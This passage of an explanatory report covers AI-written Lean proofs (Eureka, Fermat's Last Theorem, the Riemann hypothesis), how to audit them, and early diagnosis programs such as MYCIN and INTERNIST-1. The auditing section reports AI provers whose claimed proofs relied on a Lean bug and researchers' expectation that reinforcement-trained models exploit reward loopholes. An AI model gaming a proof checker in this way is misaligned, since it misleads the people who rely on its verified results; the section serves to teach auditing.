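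The researchers then gave the nine solved problems to a basic agent, in which copies of Gemini worked separately with only Lean's feedback, and it solved them all. The basic agent cost two to five times as much as the full system on two of the harder problems, but about half as much on most of the others. The researchers compared the two only on problems the full system had already solved, so we can't tell from this test which of the other 344 the basic agent might have solved. The choice of language model mattered more, as the basic agent solved none of the nine with smaller Gemini models. AlphaProof on its own also solved none.

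### Eureka and the price of a proof

By late 2026, the loop had become cheap to run on problems at the level of a student competition. *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public service of the same name that runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general model whose weights anyone can download. The service proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from past Putnam competitions. At list prices, this would have cost $0.17 per problem, including failed attempts. Most other systems with similar scores report between $3.52 and $74 per problem, though they don't all calculate costs in the same way.

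Much of this success came from repeated runs. Eureka proved 85.7% of the PutnamBench problems in its first run, and new runs that started from the saved work raised this to 99.7%. The model did most of its reasoning in the first third of a run and then mainly tried out steps in Lean. When a single agent worked on a problem, the model's output took 86% of the time and Lean's checking took 9%, so a faster version of Lean would save little time.

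Eureka did less well where Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. On a set of graduate-level problems about random processes, it proved 97% of those that used existing definitions, but 72% of those whose statements had to assume the properties of objects that Mathlib doesn't define.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Around 1637, Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles needed a year to repair it, partly with Richard Taylor, and published the 129-page proof in 1995.

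Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 2024, with five years of funding. Earlier projects of this kind had been slow. *Prove2Me* (2026) cites the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which volunteers took about eighteen months to formalize a result by Peter Scholze. In August 2026, agents running Claude, Anthropic's language model, produced a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument from a 1995 exposition and contained no major new mathematics, unlike the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that AI helped to find in November.

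The first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated work, according to DAPLab, the Columbia University group of Tianyi Peng, who led the effort as an Anthropic researcher. About 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, came from these attempts.

In *LeanMarathon*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain that changing one definition can break distant proofs, and that one wrong lemma can make hours of later work irrelevant. An agent that judges its own work also tends to be overconfident. Their system divides the job among agents, each of which may edit only a small part of a shared plan. It formalized the seven main theorems of two research papers. A commercial single-agent system had failed on both papers after tens of hours.

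The Fermat project succeeded after Peng moved it to Prove2Me, a platform his group had built. Prove2Me stores a formalization as a graph of "cards". Each card holds one theorem statement, a description in ordinary language and, eventually, a proof. The proof may use the statements of the cards below it before anyone has proved them. One agent can therefore show that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from a few other theorems while dozens of other agents work on those. Agents also used the graph to choose what to prove next, and searched the descriptions for results they could reuse. Because Prove2Me keeps statements and proofs in separate files, Lean doesn't have to recheck every proof below a card.

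Near the top of the graph, the argument is a proof by contradiction. A counterexample to Fermat's claim would produce a strange object called a Frey curve. Wiles's argument shows that this curve would correspond to a modular form, a highly symmetric kind of function. Theorems by Barry Mazur and Kenneth Ribet show that there would then be a modular form of a type that doesn't exist, so there is no counterexample.

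Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes the run day by day. The agents started on August 7 and had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's part, but they finished it that evening. A step in another part, estimated to take weeks, took a little over two hours on the tenth day. At 10 p.m. on August 17, an agent proved the last open statement, and within seconds the platform marked every card above it as proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

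People on the team occasionally commented on priorities. They wrote no mathematics, and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem.

Before working on a statement, the agents usually had other agents check that it was true. They did this mainly to save effort, since Lean would not have accepted a proof of a false lemma from true premises. But on the last day, one agent approved a false lemma because it had argued for a particular case without calculating it. A second agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before anyone had started a proof.

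After Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved, an agent told the project's readers that an independent recheck was still to come. The platform had checked each card separately, so two cards that relied on each other could both have passed. The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems and then built them as a single Lean project. That build would have failed if the final theorem had depended on a `sorry` or on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. An independent reimplementation of the kernel also accepted the proof.

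The proof has 13 million lines, or about 10.5 million excluding boilerplate, and is more than five times as long as Mathlib. An internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 produced about six billion tokens (short pieces of text) while working on it. Smaller projects need far less. Agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

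Buzzard reviewed the Fermat proof and said it needs "no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics". He also considers such machine-written proofs robust enough to build on, but this one would take a lot of work to reuse. The agents proved only the special cases of Mazur's, Ribet's and Wiles's theorems that the argument needed. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. Upgrading to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib required changes to 26% of the proof files. The team removed the agents' comments before publication, which makes the proof harder to read. Buzzard's own project is slower partly because its contributors write general, readable results suitable for Mathlib.

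### New theorems and Lean's part in them

AI systems also proved major new theorems in the autumn of 2026. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. It proved that solutions of the equations for a fluid under an outside force can break down in finite time. Its Lean proof used a statement of the problem from *Formal Conjectures* with only technical changes, so nobody had to rely on OpenAI's translation of the problem into Lean.

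The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced related results hours before OpenAI did. He had Lean proofs of three of them but held back a fourth because Lean had not finished checking its proof. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow observed on the blog Computational Complexity that mathematicians now use Lean as a kind of time-stamp, to claim a theorem before explaining it in writing.

In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Both proofs had Lean versions, as Scott Aaronson noted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). A day later, OpenAI released a proof that the fastest way to multiply two large n × n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations. Its Lean version covers the exponent, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). In December, an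 OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The main result has a Lean proof, as the news site GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

### What does the symbolic part contribute?

Belle and Marcus count AlphaProof as a success for neuro-symbolic AI. They argue that making language models larger will not be enough for reliable reasoning, and that a separate logical solver is "unavoidable". They cite studies in which language models failed to carry out long procedures precisely. These studies date from 2025 or earlier, and the models have improved a great deal since.

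Language models have also proved difficult theorems without a separate solver, as in the gold-medal olympiad proofs of 2025. In Aletheia, which builds on Google's Gemini Deep Think, one component writes a proof in ordinary language, another checks it for errors and a third revises it. According to Ju and colleagues, Aletheia solved four Erdős problems autonomously, as well as six of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had not yet released.

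A language model's proof in ordinary language still has to be checked. Ju and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 Pro a question about algebraic groups, and it gave a completely wrong proof. Their own system, Rethlas, answered the question correctly in ordinary language. Rethlas uses a second language model to look for errors, but that model can also make mistakes. For an open problem from 2014, they used another system, Archon, to translate Rethlas's proof into Lean, and Archon had to fill several gaps in the proof.

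Moalla and colleagues apply the "bitter lesson" to the software around the model. This is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human expertise. Their loop gives the model Lean's feedback and a summary of its earlier attempts but no prescribed plan. With the same language model, the loop did better than the full AlphaProof Nexus on five Erdős problems, judged by cost and success rate together. It also solved the hardest 2025 Putnam problem for $82, whereas another team had designed a special procedure for that problem and given it a budget of $1,000. Tsoukalas and colleagues had themselves expected the advantage of their elaborate agent to shrink as language models improved.

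These results count against elaborate search procedures more than against Belle and Marcus's view, because even the simplest of these loops uses Lean to check the model's work. How well the model is connected to Lean matters a great deal. Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 in an earlier simple loop but overtook it in h1 on the same budget. Moalla and colleagues attribute this to more efficient use of tools and saved context.

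It is less clear whether Lean helps a model find mathematical ideas or only helps it write them in Lean. Kung and colleagues' result of zero out of 12 doesn't settle this, because every answer had to be in Lean. A better test would give a model the same budget with and without Lean, ask for proofs in English, and have experts mark them. Anthropic reports that Claude seems to use partial Lean proofs to test its hypotheses, much as it uses numerical simulations, but this is an impression rather than a measurement.

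Guarantees are the strongest part of Belle and Marcus's case. A language model's approval of a proof is only as reliable as the model, whereas the kernel applies the same rules whichever model wrote the proof. But this guarantee is easier to get in some fields than in others. AlphaProof Nexus had most of its successes in areas such as combinatorics and number theory, where Mathlib is well developed. In other areas, someone may first have to formalize the basic definitions, as Claude's agents did for much of the theory behind Fermat's Last Theorem.

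## Auditing a machine-checked proof

When Lean accepts a proof, the proof establishes a particular formal statement. Anyone who wants to rely on the result also has to know that this statement is the intended one and that nothing tricked Lean into accepting it. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard gives four questions to ask about Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it:

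1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

Programs can do nearly all the work on the last three tests, but the first needs a person who knows both the mathematics and Lean. Buzzard was writing about the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 45% of them came with some Lean code. He expected the code to pass, but for many of the papers nobody had yet run all the tests.

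### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

Lean's arithmetic differs from school arithmetic in a few places. Its natural numbers start at 0, and subtracting one from another always gives a natural number, so 2 − 3 = 0. Dividing by zero also gives 0. Suppose someone formalizes the riddle "Five years ago, Mia was twice as old as she is now. How old is she?" The riddle has no answer, but Lean accepts this proof that it has one:

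```lean
theorem mia : ∃ n : Nat, n - 5 = 2 * n := ⟨0, rfl⟩
```

The proof gives Mia's age as 0. Lean evaluates 0 − 5 as 0, which is twice 0, so the equation holds. Using integers, which include negative numbers, doesn't fix the statement, because Mia could then be −5. The formal version also has to require that her age isn't negative, which the riddle doesn't mention because it's obvious.

The same convention can make a true statement false. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives an example with two sets. M contains the numbers a² + 1 and N contains the numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. M is {2, 5, 10, 17, …} and N is {1, 2, 5, 10, …}, so N contains all of M and one more number. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, in which b² − 4b is 0 whenever b is less than 4. N becomes {5, 10, 17, …} and M contains all of N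 instead, so the theorem cannot be proved as written.

A statement's conditions can also contradict each other, in which case any conclusion follows. One olympiad problem in the benchmark CombiBench concerns an endlessly repeating word whose shortest period is N letters. An early Lean version required that no natural number below N be a period. Its writer had overlooked 0, which is always a period because every word matches itself when shifted by 0 letters. No word met the condition, so the theorem was trivial. The benchmark's developers have since corrected it.

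Checking a statement takes much longer when Mathlib lacks the definitions it uses. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, including those of the "sporadic" groups, which fit no general pattern. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He considers Axiom's success in proving the statement by far the best evidence that it is correct. This argument is abductive because correct definitions would explain the proof's success well, whereas a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. However, a mistake that made the theorem easier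 to prove would also explain the success.

For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code never states the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4.

Even when the formal and written statements match, their proofs may differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that OpenAI's Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem does not correspond to the argument in its paper. The theorem still stands, since Lean checked a proof of it, but readers can't assume that Lean also checked the written argument. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities in all mathematical texts, though this doesn't prevent a person from checking one short statement.

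### How common are the errors?

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five popular benchmarks of Lean problems in June 2026. Their programs scanned 13 released versions, with about 10,300 problems, and produced 4,833 findings, most of them only warnings. In 1,518 places, for example, a statement divided by an expression that the program couldn't show to be nonzero. Many warnings are harmless, and a language model that read the surrounding code dismissed about a third of those on the benchmark ProverBench.

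The programs could certify 398 of the findings, for example with a counterexample to the theorem or a proof that its conditions contradict each other. Half of these were about axioms in ProverBench. Neither total gives an error rate, because the same problem often appears in several versions and one problem can have several findings.

The researchers then corrected 20 problems with certified errors. Two small models, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B, had solved none of the originals, which were unprovable. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover solved three and Kimina-Prover solved two. Errors that make a problem unprovable lower a model's score, while statements that omit part of the problem raise it. Pass rates fell when the researchers switched from ProofNet to a version in which people had repaired such omissions. The two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score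 is no evidence that the individual problems are sound.

Language models can look for mismatches in meaning that simpler programs miss. On 92 problems that people had already examined, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Provers also expose errors by accident. The Lean version of Erdős Problem 124 was weaker than the question Erdős had intended, but nobody noticed until Harmonic's system Aristotle found a trivial proof. This resembles a reasoning shortcut, in that the system met the formal requirement without solving the problem people intended.

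### Does the code compile?

To compile the code, Lean must process every file without errors. When Buzzard tried this with Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He would not vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, so Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also put the code in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of his computer, because Lean code can run other commands while it compiles and could in theory delete his files.

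A successful build doesn't guarantee that Lean has checked the main theorem. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* advises auditors to confirm that the build includes the file containing the theorem's proof. They should also check that the file proves the theorem and doesn't just state it, because a definition that names a false statement, such as 2 + 2 = 5, will still compile.

### Does it prove that statement?

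Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. The three standard ones are roughly that statements that imply each other are equal, that one can choose an element from any non-empty collection, and that equivalent objects become equal when grouped into classes. Anything else on the list is an extra assumption or the trace of a leftover `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. An extra axiom can be reasonable if it states a known theorem that is too hard to formalize, but Rute (2025) warned on the Lean forum that each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

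Names can also mislead, because Lean lets users redefine the natural numbers or the operations on them. A file can therefore contain a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but means something different. The program Comparator guards against this. The auditor writes a short "challenge" file that states the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and lists the permitted axioms. Comparator checks that the submitted theorem is the same, including the definitions behind it, and that its proof uses only those axioms, then has the kernel check the proof. The auditor therefore has to read only the challenge file and any definitions that don't come from a trusted library.

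Lean's reference manual recommends Comparator whenever a proof might be "malicious", meaning that it might exploit a bug or mislead the user. The manual puts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category.

### Does it rely on a kernel bug?

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. The most serious are soundness bugs, which let it accept a proof of a false statement. Lean's developers fixed two such bugs in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes for Lean (2026), that bug did not affect Comparator.

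The second bug was discovered through the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" made with AI assistance, which the kernel accepted because it failed to check part of an unusual kind of definition. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. De Moura (2026) recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the developers had a fix ready an hour later. This bug did affect Comparator.

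The usual protection against a kernel bug is to check the same proof with a separately written kernel. The Collatz file also passed one of these, a week-old version of nanoda, which is written in Rust. That version had an unrelated bug, already fixed in a newer one, and the file exploited both this bug and the one in the official kernel. De Moura concludes that independent kernels still help, since this false proof needed a different bug in each, but that auditors must use current versions. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied the design of that part.

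Other proof assistants have had such bugs. Breitner (2026) mentions in *Riemann con leche* that people found some during the same period, when AI models had become very good at finding them. The developers of Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq, keep a public list of its past critical bugs.

Bugs outside the kernel can also make a proof look checked when it isn't. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that made Lean display a very short bogus proof as checked. An earlier bug let Lean report success on theorems that had never reached the kernel, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three supposed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that relied on it. They expect models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any loophole that earns a reward, but Breitner has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless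 someone asked it to. Both could be right, because training can reward a model for using a bug it hit on by accident.

Lean's developers now encourage people to write more checkers, and the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site, lists 36. Breitner's checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof, based on set theory, that it can't accept a proof of a false statement. The formal proof covers possible flaws in Lean's logic as well as programming mistakes.

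### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function, ζ(s), takes complex numbers as inputs, and its zeros (the points where it equals 0) govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Some zeros are at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the others have real part 1/2.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released without an accompanying paper a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes its 175,187 Lean files, which contain about 17 million lines and 819,000 theorems and lemmas.

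The statement is much shorter. Alpöge used the one in Mathlib, which comes from the work that Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe. In ordinary notation, it is that for every complex number s,

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s ≠ −2(n + 1) for every natural number n, then Re(s) = 1/2.

Here n starts at 0, so the third condition excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains that the condition s ≠ 1 is there because of Lean's convention about dividing by zero. In ordinary mathematics ζ has no value at 1, but a function in Lean has a value everywhere. Mathlib's construction involves 1/(1 − s), which Lean evaluates as 0 when s is 1, and this makes ζ(1) about −0.977. Loeffler's first version of the statement lacked the condition, until Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been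 0, that version would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. The value isn't 0, so the condition makes no difference, but even experts needed a second look at a one-line statement.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, published detailed records of their checks. Both ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had helped to write the proof. That matters little, since the verdicts came from ordinary programs that other people also ran. These were the main results:

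| Question | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the statement match? | Experts in Lean and number theory examined Mathlib's definition | It is the Riemann hypothesis |
| Does the code compile? | Sutherland, Rubinstein and dozens of others compiled it | No errors |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement, and Lean listed the axioms | Same statement, only the three standard axioms |
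| Does it rely on a kernel bug? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers examined the proof | All accepted it |

On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and proof were both correct, with a paragraph on each of Buzzard's questions. The final checks used an exported copy of the proof, which can't run commands, so hidden code in the original files could not interfere with the checkers.

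Maier reports that by the next morning Lean's kernel had accepted every file separately but was still checking the exported proof. At that point Comparator had matched the statements but not finished its kernel checks. Older versions of con-leche and a related checker had returned no verdict because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. The newer version of con-leche accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads.

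The release also proves four theorems that Mathlib doesn't state. One restates the Riemann hypothesis, and the other three extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of ζ that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ... The communities' certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis, so an auditor has to read the definitions of the others. For example, two of them apply only to zeros whose real part is strictly greater than 0. They would be false if they also applied to zeros with real part exactly 0, which some L-functions have. For all five theorems, a person has to read about 24 lines, including the list of axioms.

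On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a rewritten proof of the same five theorems, also made with Claude and only about 76,000 lines long. Rubinstein ran Comparator on it with six kernels, and all six accepted it within five hours. The new version uses a different edition of Mathlib. Sutherland found that the main definitions are the same in both editions but some of the definitions they rely on differ, and he has not formally checked that the two editions' definitions are equivalent. Still, two very different proofs have now passed, which makes it even less likely that the result depends on a kernel bug.

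### Checking and understanding

The audit establishes that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but it doesn't show why. Alpöge acknowledges that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He and Claude drafted a version in ordinary language, which ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he decided not to publish it. He says the proof descends from Stepanov's method, which mathematicians had used for a simpler analogue of the problem, and he credits Claude with the decisive idea for adapting it.

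The proof contains less new mathematics than its length suggests. The final argument takes up only 6.6% of the original code, according to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026). The rest builds the tools it needs, including a lot of established mathematics that was missing from Mathlib. The explanation is still far from finished. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, produced with the help of AI models, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others that the guide doesn't fully prove.

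Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, are the most critical. In 1979 they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which readers criticize the proof, generalize it and absorb it into their own work. DeMillo and Lipton now call OpenAI's 722 papers "industrial pollution", because mathematicians have limited attention and can't digest so many dense proofs. Their 2026 paper appeared just before the Riemann proof, but their objection applies to it too.

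Benjamin Friedman takes a milder position in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but regards that belief as an appeal to authority and doesn't claim to know that a theorem is true before studying the proof. By that standard, mathematicians use many theorems they don't know to be true, since they often cite results whose proofs they haven't read. A Lean proof at least lets them rerun the check.

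Human readers can also miss errors. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had already spent months going through the draft. Later that day, readers wrote to Vakil about problems that AI models had helped them find. This is only one case, and the proof was still a draft, but it suggests that the social process finds mistakes more slowly and less reliably than a kernel does. The case doesn't answer DeMillo and Lipton's point about attention.

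*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects other reactions. Scott Aaronson considers a Lean certificate the strongest check available, but expects that extracting the proof's ideas will take years. Terence Tao ranks recent AI-assisted results by how "digested" they are, and puts this one at the least digested end, among proofs that exist only in Lean. Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine* predicted that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it.

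Whether that is enough depends on what someone wants from the theorem. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption without reading the proof. A number theorist who hopes to apply the method to another problem needs to understand the ideas. For now, they have to look for them in Rubinstein's unfinished guide or in a longer edition of Sernau's proof, which has explanatory notes and about 300,000 lines of code.

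## Diagnosis programs that explain a patient's findings

A doctor starts with findings such as a fever and a stiff neck and looks for the disease that would explain them. This is abduction, so the conclusion can be wrong even if every step is sound, and no proof-checking kernel can certify it. From the 1970s, researchers built programs that reasoned this way and tested several of them against doctors.

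### MYCIN's rules

MYCIN, a program from Stanford University, advised doctors on treating serious infections. Doctors often have to choose an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the organism, so the program had to work from partial evidence. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, describes its first 200 rules. One of them is:

- If the organism is gram-negative (a result of a laboratory stain), rod-shaped and aerobic, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

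MYCIN used backward chaining, as the lamp program did, but it could also put questions to the doctor. A consultation began roughly like this:

1. The top rule recommends treatment if the patient has an organism that requires it.
2. Another rule states that an organism requires treatment if it is associated with significant disease.
3. A third states that an organism is probably significant if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile.
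4. No rule can establish where the sample came from, so the program asks the doctor.

For laboratory results, MYCIN reversed the order, asking the doctor first and trying to infer the result only if the doctor didn't know it.

The 0.8 in the rule is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (definitely false) to +1 (definitely true). Suppose the doctor is certain that the organism is gram-negative (1.0), fairly sure that it is a rod (0.8) and less sure that it is aerobic (0.6). MYCIN takes the lowest of these, 0.6, and multiplies it by the rule's own factor, which gives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If a second rule supports the same conclusion with a factor of 0.5, the program combines the two factors, X and Y, as

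X + Y(1 − X) = 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74.

The second rule has removed half of the remaining doubt.

Evidence against a conclusion caused trouble at first, because MYCIN simply subtracted it. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a later chapter on the project, gives the example of eight or nine rules that together support a conclusion at 0.999. One opposing rule with a factor of 0.8 would cut this to 0.199, just under the 0.2 that MYCIN required before it treated anything as known. From about 1977, the program instead combined factors of opposite sign as

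(X + Y) / (1 − min(|X|, |Y|)),

which gives 0.199 / 0.2, or about 0.99.

Certainty factors look like probabilities but don't behave like them. Ten rules with a factor of only 0.3 each combine to give 0.97, even if all ten rest on much the same evidence. Some factors also reflect how much harm a mistake could do. MYCIN gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in patients with burns, partly because this bacterium is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. An auditor therefore can't tell from a factor of 0.8 whether the organism is likely or just too dangerous to ignore.

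The exact numbers mattered little for treatment. William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every rule's factor to 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1. The list of suspected organisms changed in five cases, but the recommended drugs changed in only one. When they rounded to 0, ½ or 1 instead, the list changed in nine cases and the drugs in three. One antibiotic often works against many organisms, so a somewhat wrong diagnosis could still lead to the right prescription, whereas a program that had to name a single disease would not have had this room for error.

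### What MYCIN could explain

When MYCIN asked for the source of a sample, a doctor could type "WHY" to see which rule needed the information and what goal that rule served. MYCIN would then cite the rule about sterile sites and the goal of deciding whether the organism was significant. It also recorded every inference and the rule behind it so that it could answer questions about how it had reached a conclusion. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions.

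MYCIN's explanations were faithful because they came from the record of the run, but the program couldn't justify the rules themselves. The early version couldn't explain its drug choices this way, because it selected drugs with ordinary program code.

### The blinded test

An early evaluation of MYCIN on blood infections was hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the computer and disagreed among themselves about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) therefore ran a blinded test, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A doctor who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult past cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, put all the prescriptions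 into a standard format and randomized their order. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated them without knowing that a computer had taken part.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases (of 10) that most judges found acceptable | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | **65%** | **7** | **0** |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
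| Actual treatment | 57.5% | **7** | **0** |
| Five Stanford specialists (average) | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

The test shows that MYCIN was about as good as specialists on these ten cases. It received only two more favourable ratings out of 80 than the best Stanford specialist, which is too small a difference to show that it was better than the best doctors. The patients' own doctors had also covered every treatable organism, but often with more drugs than necessary. In eight cases they prescribed two or three drugs, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

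The judges rejected about a third of even the top-rated prescriptions, a sign of how much specialists differ. In all three cases where MYCIN's prescription lacked majority approval, it had prescribed penicillin alone and at least half of the judges preferred two drugs. Inspecting MYCIN's derivation could not settle such a disagreement, because a valid chain of rules could lead to either prescription. The judges also assessed the prescriptions only on paper, so the test did not measure whether patients recovered.

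### INTERNIST-1 and the unexplained findings

MYCIN accumulated evidence for each hypothesis separately. INTERNIST-1, which Harry Pople, Jack Myers and others developed at the University of Pittsburgh, also looked at what each hypothesis left unexplained. It covered most of internal medicine, with profiles of more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 possible findings. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, explain how the program scored a disease:

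| Comparison with the patient | Rating | Points, from lowest rating to highest |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has a finding that the disease explains | How strongly the finding suggests the disease (0–5) | 1, 4, 10, 20, 40, 80 |
| The patient lacks a finding that the disease can cause | How often the disease causes the finding (1–5) | −1, −4, −7, −15, −30 |
| The patient has a finding that the disease doesn't explain | How much the finding needs explaining (1–5) | −2, −6, −10, −20, −40 |

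Suppose a patient has jaundice, spider-like blood vessels on the skin, a low level of the protein albumin and a history of recent drinking. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, jaundice adds 4 points to the disease's score and the other three findings add 10 each. Most patients with the disease have a fever, so if this one doesn't, the score drops by 15. If the patient also has an unrelated finding of medium importance, the score drops by another 10, to 9.

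INTERNIST-1's decision to accept a disease depended only on its lead over competing diseases. Two diseases counted as competitors if the findings that one left unexplained were all among those the other left unexplained. Otherwise the patient might have both. The program accepted the leading disease if it had no competitors or was at least 90 points ahead of the nearest one. If the lead was smaller, the program asked more questions. After accepting a disease, it set aside every finding that the disease explained and began again with the rest, so it could diagnose several diseases in one patient. It could not withdraw a diagnosis if later evidence contradicted it.

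Miller and colleagues tested the program on 19 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. In each published case, an expert discussant had reasoned through the findings before a pathologist revealed the answer. The patients had 43 major diagnoses in all:

| Result | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital doctors | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | **29** |
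| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | **8** |
| Incorrect diagnoses given | **11** | 13 | 13 |

INTERNIST-1 came fairly close to the hospital doctors, but the test favoured it. The researchers reviewed 42 cases and kept only those whose major diagnoses were all in the program's knowledge base. The knowledge base held an estimated 70–75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine, so a patient with three major diagnoses had at best about a 42% chance of being fully covered. For the other patients, INTERNIST-1 could not have found every major diagnosis, because at least one was missing from its knowledge base.

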